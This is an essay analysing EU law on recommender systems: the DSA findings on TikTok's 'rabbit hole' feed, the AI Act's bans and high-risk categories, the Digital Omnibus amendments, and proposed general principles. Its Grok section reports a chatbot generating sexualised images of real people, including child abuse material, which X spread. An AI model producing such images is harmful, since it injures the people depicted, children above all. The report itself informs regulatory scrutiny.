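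The latest preliminary finding, on 6 November, concerned the recommender system behind TikTok's "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission was concerned about repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin's (2026) *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments, but investigators found that it had not analysed them properly. If that finding stands, a platform that names a risk without properly analysing it does not comply with article 34.

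The February and July findings had already called for changes to engagement-based recommender systems, so officials were a little generous in telling journalists that the November finding was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged such a system on a major social media platform. But the November finding is more precise about what should change. As Chan (2026) reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to the preferences users state explicitly and make its controls easier to reach. This would be a major change for a short-video feed, because the system can record viewing time for every video, while most viewers press "like" on only a few.

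The Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button, which the company had pointed to, did not effectively reduce how often the feed recommended harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) sees implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open in July.

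### Grok and generative AI

Generative AI can add to systemic risk when users post synthetic material made elsewhere, or when a platform builds a generator into its own service. X did the latter with the chatbot Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexualised positions. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok generated and X spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

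On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation that examines, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's features before launching them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The DSA requires such an assessment for features with a critical impact on risk. Assessing them before launch matters because a yearly report could have come months after the images had spread.

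On the same day, the Commission extended its December 2023 investigation into X's recommender systems to cover X's switch to a system based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. Both investigations are open, and the Commission had announced no preliminary finding on either subject by early December. Vergnolle argues that if regulators cannot enforce the rules effectively over child abuse images, they have little hope of doing so for more contested harms.

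The Board's second report treats generative AI as a factor in nearly every category of risk, from fake product reviews to election disinformation. Democracy Reporting International, a civil society group, told the Board that several chatbots had given false information about candidates and voting procedures in response to ordinary questions. Platforms reported measures such as labels and watermarks on AI-generated content, blocks on certain prompts, and tests in which staff act as attackers.

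Schwemer spoke at an online session on generative AI and systemic risk on 25 June 2026, alongside Buse Raziye Çetin of AI Forensics and John Albert of the University of Amsterdam. The DSA Observatory's *Learning Call (25 June): GenAI and the DSA’s Systemic Risk Framework* lists the Grok investigation and the possible designation of services like ChatGPT as very large search engines among the topics.

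### Autoplay and self-harm on the larger video platform

Suppose the hypothetical video platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU has 6 million users under 18. While preparing its yearly assessment, it finds that 30,000 of them saw ten or more videos about self-harm in a single week, mostly through autoplay. All these figures are invented.

The platform should record this as a risk to minors and to mental well-being, and also consider the rights of the child. It then needs to find the cause. Its recommender system treats videos watched to the end as the best sign of what a person wants. Autoplay lets a video run to the end even if the viewer never chose it, so a teenager who leaves the app running after one sad video appears to want more sad videos. The harm could be irreversible, so the platform should rate its severity as high even though it affects only 0.5 percent of minors.

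Some of the videos encourage self-harm or explain how to do it. The platform removes these immediately because its terms prohibit them and some may be illegal. Most of the rest are personal accounts, including stories of recovery. Deleting them all would disproportionately restrict expression and could take away something that helps people. The non-profiling option wouldn't be enough, because minors would have to find it and, by queuing videos from the same channel, it could keep them on one about self-harm.

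After the removals, the platform tests three changes for two weeks on randomly chosen accounts that it believes belong to minors. A fourth group keeps the existing version for comparison.

| Version | Minors who saw ten or more self-harm videos in a week, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Existing autoplay | 450 |
| Existing autoplay, plus a notice with a helpline number | 430 |
| Autoplay off by default | 190 |
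| Autoplay off by default, and autoplayed videos no longer count as a sign of interest | 90 |

The notice may help some people find support, but it barely reduces exposure. The last version cuts exposure by 80 percent, so the platform should adopt it and can keep the notice too. The platform should also check that minors aren't turning autoplay back on or finding the same videos through search, and that recovery videos are still easy to find. Night-time viewing is also worth measuring, given the Commission's criticism of TikTok and Meta.

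The figures in the table show whether turning off autoplay for minors worked. The Commission judged TikTok's "not interested" button in the same way, by whether it reduced harmful recommendations. A report that said only that 95 percent of minors now have autoplay off would be weaker, because it would show that the platform had introduced the measure but not that the measure worked.

The platform sends its assessment and a description of the measures to the Commission and its national regulator. It must also publish them, along with the audit report and its response to the auditor's recommendations. It may remove confidential information from the published versions, although some civil society groups want platforms to publish test results like these. With the best version, about 5,400 minors a week would still see ten or more of the videos, so the platform should explain why it stopped there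 or test a further measure, such as limiting how many self-harm videos the queue can play in a row.

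## The AI Act and recommender systems outside the platform rules

The DSA's recommender duties do not apply to the hypothetical music streaming service or the court's case-search tool, but the AI Act can apply to both. The Act covers AI systems in almost any product or service, regardless of the number of users or whether the public supplies the content.

Schwemer asked whether recommender systems were AI systems under the AI Act proposal, whether its ban on manipulation covered them, whether they were high-risk, and whether they needed a label. The answers mattered because the proposal banned some uses of AI, imposed design duties on high-risk systems, required disclosure for a few others and left the rest alone.

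### Is it an AI system?

Schwemer called the proposal's definition of AI broad and thought that recommender systems fell within it "at first glance". Article 3(1) covered software built with any of several listed techniques, including machine learning, logic-based methods and ordinary statistics. Even a shop that ranked products by average rating might have been using AI under this definition.

Article 3(1) of the AI Act drops the original proposal's list of AI techniques. An AI system must now infer from its input how to generate outputs, and the definition names recommendations as one kind of output. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The definition therefore covers a model that has learned from viewing histories what to play next, but not a feed that simply puts the newest post first, although that feed is still a recommender system under the DSA.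 A case-search tool probably falls outside the AI Act if it matches keywords by a fixed formula, and inside if it has learned which judgments are relevant.

### Is it prohibited manipulation?

Article 5 of the proposed AI Act banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also banned systems that exploited a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Recital 16 referred to an intention to distort behaviour, which few designers of video feeds would have. Schwemer found the scope of the bans vague and expected an important debate about social media.

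The adopted article 5 is wider in some respects. It adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to subliminal ones, and covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. It also covers vulnerabilities due to a person's social or economic situation. But the harm must now be significant, and the ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision.

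If a teenager's autoplay queue filled with videos about self-harm, a regulator would struggle to show that autoplay was a purposefully manipulative technique. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is a better basis because it doesn't require such a technique, but the regulator would still have to connect the feed to a change in the teenager's behaviour and to significant harm. Under the DSA, the Commission only has to show that the platform assessed the risk badly or chose inadequate measures, which is easier to prove.

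The ban in article 5 of the AI Act matters more for services that the DSA's recommender rules don't cover, such as a betting app that supplies its own games. The ban could apply if the app's recommender learned to push high-stakes games at customers chasing their losses. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ordinary suggestions fall outside the ban, since recital 29 accepts common and lawful commercial practices.

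### Is it high-risk?

Schwemer thought recommender systems for shopping and entertainment were not high-risk, but a system that helps a court find legal sources might be. Annex III of the adopted Act, which lists the high-risk uses, supports both views. It leaves out shopping and entertainment recommenders but still includes AI systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case.

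The legislature then added an exception that makes his second answer less certain. Under article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. Recital 53 gives indexing and searching files as examples. The supplier of a case-search tool could rely on this exception. Its argument is good if the tool only retrieves the judgments a judge asks for, but weaker if the tool ranks 200 precedents by predicted relevance, because a busy judge may read only the first ten. A supplier that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before selling the tool.

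If the tool is high-risk, the supplier must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of its data and design it so that people can oversee it. A tool that learned relevance from the judgments that judges had opened in the past might favour famous cases and put a recent ruling that departs from them on the fifth page. The supplier would have to look for that problem, correct it and give judges a way to notice if it recurs. Schwemer noted that the proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete". No database of judgments could meet that standard, and Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted, requires it only to the best extent possible.

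Recommender systems are more clearly high-risk in recruitment, which Schwemer didn't discuss. Annex III lists AI systems used to place targeted job advertisements and to filter applications. A job site that predicts who should see a vacancy will usually profile its users, and a listed system that profiles people does not qualify for the article 6(3) exception. Schwemer expected little overlap between high-risk AI systems and the recommender systems of very large platforms. LinkedIn's job recommendations are probably an example of that overlap, because LinkedIn is a designated platform.

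The overlap would have been much larger under an amendment the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which listed as high-risk the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend user-generated content. The final law left this out. Annex III does list AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but a feed designed to hold attention doesn't have that purpose, even if it sways some voters.

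Parliament's amendment would have required TikTok and YouTube to meet standards on data, record-keeping and human oversight, whereas the DSA lets them choose their own measures. It would also have led to two risk assessments of the same feed. Recital 118 of the adopted AI Act avoids this by presuming that a very large platform meets the corresponding AI Act obligations through its DSA risk management, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. The presumption has little effect for most feeds, because a system that isn't high-risk has few such obligations.

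### Must it carry a label?

Article 52 of the proposed AI Act required providers to tell people they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. Schwemer expected the rule to matter little in practice for recommender systems, since people rarely think a human is choosing their next video. Article 50 of the final Act keeps both the duty and the exception, so his assessment holds for ordinary feeds.

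It holds less well for recommendations made in conversation. A shop might give its chatbot a human name and let it suggest a coat, and some customers could believe they were talking to a member of staff. The chatbot's supplier must then make sure that it tells customers it is an AI system. That disclosure would still not tell them why the chatbot suggested that coat or whether the manufacturer had paid for the suggestion.

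### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 text of the AI Act on 8 July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording, with additions in green and deletions in red. The dates below follow the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

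| Applies from | Rules | Recommender systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on manipulation; staff training in AI | Any that is an AI system |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of AI; right to complain | Mainly those that talk to users |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None directly |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | Job advertising, perhaps case search |
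| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Few, if any |

The Annex III duties would originally have applied from August 2026, so the case-search supplier has gained 16 months. It may have longer if it sells the tool before the new date and doesn't significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 ended that grace period on 2 August 2030. European Parliament Research counted only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, on quality management.

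The December 2026 bans respond to the kind of images Grok produced. They apply to the systems that generate such images, so the DSA still governs the feeds that spread them.

The 2026 regulation also changes who enforces the AI Act on very large platforms. Recital 32 gives the Commission the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems built into them. It makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties the "first point of entry" for examining such systems, although the Commission's AI Office can investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. That condition could slow a case about LinkedIn's job recommendations, where the same evidence might be relevant to both laws.

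Two smaller changes affect recommender systems that are not high-risk, which the proposal barely regulated. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to anyone, including a music service, who provides or uses an AI system professionally. It originally required them to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Since the amendment, they must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level.

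The new article 4a is more useful for fairness. It lets companies process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when this is necessary to find and correct harmful bias. A music service could use it to test whether its system recommends artists of one ethnic origin less often than comparable artists of another, though the article doesn't require the test.

### What affected people can do

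Schwemer noted that the DSA proposal would give people using a platform information and some choice about its recommender systems. The AI Act proposal instead regulated design and development, and gave no rights to the people a system affected. Its "users" (called "deployers" in the adopted law) were the organisations that operated AI systems. In the case-search example, the user was the court, and the people whose cases it decided had no role.

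The adopted AI Act partly changed this. Under article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 110 allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions. A listener who thinks a music service is manipulating people can therefore complain, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. Article 54 of the DSA, by contrast, lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of its rules.

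Article 86 of the AI Act goes further for a small group. It gives a person a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

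A job applicant rejected on the basis of an automated ranking could use this right. A losing party might try to use it against a court, but would have to show that the judge based the decision on the tool's ranking and did not just use the tool to find a precedent. In practice, nobody can rely on the right before December 2027, when the high-risk classification starts to apply. A listener who wonders why a music service keeps playing the same artist has no such right, so Schwemer's contrast still describes most recommender systems.

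### Basic principles for every recommender system

Schwemer's main proposal was that lawmakers identify "basic first principles" for recommender systems in general. He suggested that these cover transparency, users' influence over recommendations, and fairness. Lawmakers could then build on them with stricter or different rules for particular content, such as hate speech or copyrighted works, and for particular uses, such as news. He thought this would make the law simpler and more durable than separate rules for each sector would.

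Schwemer cautioned that contexts and purposes "vary greatly". Recommending a precedent to a judge may raise different problems from recommending a song. He had already asked in his May 2021 slides on copyright whether common problems needed common solutions, and noted that "profiling ≠ profiling". The answer differs for each of the three subjects.

Transparency is the easiest requirement to generalise. A streaming service can describe its main criteria for recommendations as easily as a video platform can, and a court has even more reason to know how its search tool ranks judgments. A short rule requiring a clear explanation of the main criteria would suit all of them, though the details would differ.

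User influence is harder to cover with a general rule. A listener benefits from being able to turn profiling off or ask for less of one genre. But if two judges could each adjust a search tool to their own preferences, they might see different precedents for the same question. The court would want the tool to give every judge the same results, and perhaps to offer no personalisation. A general principle could require operators to justify how much control they give users, but a general right to adjust the ranking would be a mistake.

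Fairness would need the most work before it could become a rule. In music, it could mean fairness to listeners, who want songs they like, or to artists, who want a chance to be heard. The slides listed user satisfaction, accuracy and cultural diversity as possible measures of a good recommender system. A service can improve one of these while making another worse, so a law that required fairness without choosing a measure would leave that choice to the company.

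The strongest objection to starting with transparency is that people can understand a system and still be unable to change it. A teenager could read that a platform ranks videos by expected viewing time and still watch until 3 a.m. The Commission asks for design changes in its preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta for much the same reason. Schwemer's proposal partly meets the objection because it also covers influence and fairness. But none of his three subjects clearly includes a duty to prevent harm, which articles 34 and 35 of the DSA add for the largest services. General principles would be stronger with a modest version of that duty.

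### Music and missing data

Music illustrates both the gap in the law and the limits of relying on transparency alone to fill it. *Ensuring the Visibility and Accessibility of European Creative Content* (Senftleben, Margoni et al., 2022), an article by ten authors including Schwemer, examines the metadata attached to creative works, such as who made and owns them. When metadata is wrong or incomplete, works become harder to find and license, and royalties arrive late or not at all. Users may give up looking or turn to pirated copies.

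Recommender systems can make this worse. For example, a small label might deliver a Slovenian song twice, once with the singer's name misspelled and both times without a language tag. The service counts the plays separately, so each copy looks less popular than the song is. Because the language tag is missing, a listener who asks for Slovenian music doesn't get the song. Few people hear it, so the system collects little evidence that anyone likes it and recommends it even less.

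A truthful statement that the service ranks songs by popularity and similarity would not reveal any of this. Turning off profiling wouldn't help either, since a chart based on total plays would rely on the same faulty count. Article 10 of the AI Act addresses this type of problem by requiring suitable and sufficiently representative data, but only for high-risk systems. A music service could follow it voluntarily. Schwemer saw this as one way for the high-risk rules to reach other recommender systems, and article 95 of the adopted Act still encourages it.

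Senftleben and colleagues suggest that rights holders supply harmonised data that different services could use, and that the services make their recommender systems more transparent and accountable in return. Services need reliable data to match songs with listeners, while labels and artists want to know why a system promotes some works and not others.

The authors see article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive as a possible source of the data. It requires upload platforms to make best efforts to keep a work off their service if the rights holder has given them the necessary information. Rights holders therefore have a reason to provide accurate ownership data, which the EU could collect in a shared repository. The authors note that the United States had already taken steps towards an integrated data space for music, in operation from January 2021. A shared repository could also help smaller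 services, because large companies can more easily clean data and fight lawsuits over it.

The plan has two weaknesses. Article 17 applies to platforms such as YouTube, so it gives nobody a new reason to send better data to a streaming service with a licensed catalogue. And the information needed to block a song mostly identifies the song and its owners, whereas a listener looking for Slovenian folk music needs its language and genre. The repository would have to collect more information than article 17 requires.

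A trade in which labels negotiate for transparency could also leave listeners out, because services may explain their systems only to the labels. A legal duty to inform the public would avoid that, and the trade could then cover the more detailed information that only rights holders need.

Video already has a rule of the more specific kind Schwemer had in mind. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which appears on his slides, requires on-demand video services to reserve at least 30 percent of their catalogues for European works and to give those works prominence. Netflix therefore has to promote European works, even though the DSA's recommender rules don't apply to it. The directive has no equivalent rule for music streaming. Such a rule would depend on good metadata, because a service has to identify European songs before it can promote them.

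### Simplifying the overlapping laws

The EU is now reviewing its digital laws together, which gives Schwemer's proposal more practical relevance than it had in 2021. The Commission is preparing a "digital fitness check" of the laws' cumulative effect, planned for the first quarter of 2027 according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. Schwemer and nine co-authors wrote *The Oslo Submission on the Digital Omnibus and the Digital Fitness Check* (2026), which is listed on his BI Norwegian Business School page.

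A second proposed omnibus law, on data, privacy and platforms, is still going through the legislature. MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker* lists a Council position on 22 October 2026 and a parliamentary committee's 10 November vote on its opinion, but no adoption. The proposal would amend the GDPR, whose definition of profiling the DSA uses. If the legislature narrowed the meaning of personal data, platforms could use more information in a feed and still describe the feed as not based on profiling.

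The same proposal would repeal the 2019 regulation on fairness towards business users. There is a case for repeal because much of that regulation now overlaps with the DSA. But article 5 of the regulation also requires search engines to describe the main parameters of their rankings, and article 27 of the DSA doesn't cover search engines. Unless the legislature keeps that duty or moves it elsewhere, search engines would have to explain less after the repeal than a video platform with 5 million users.
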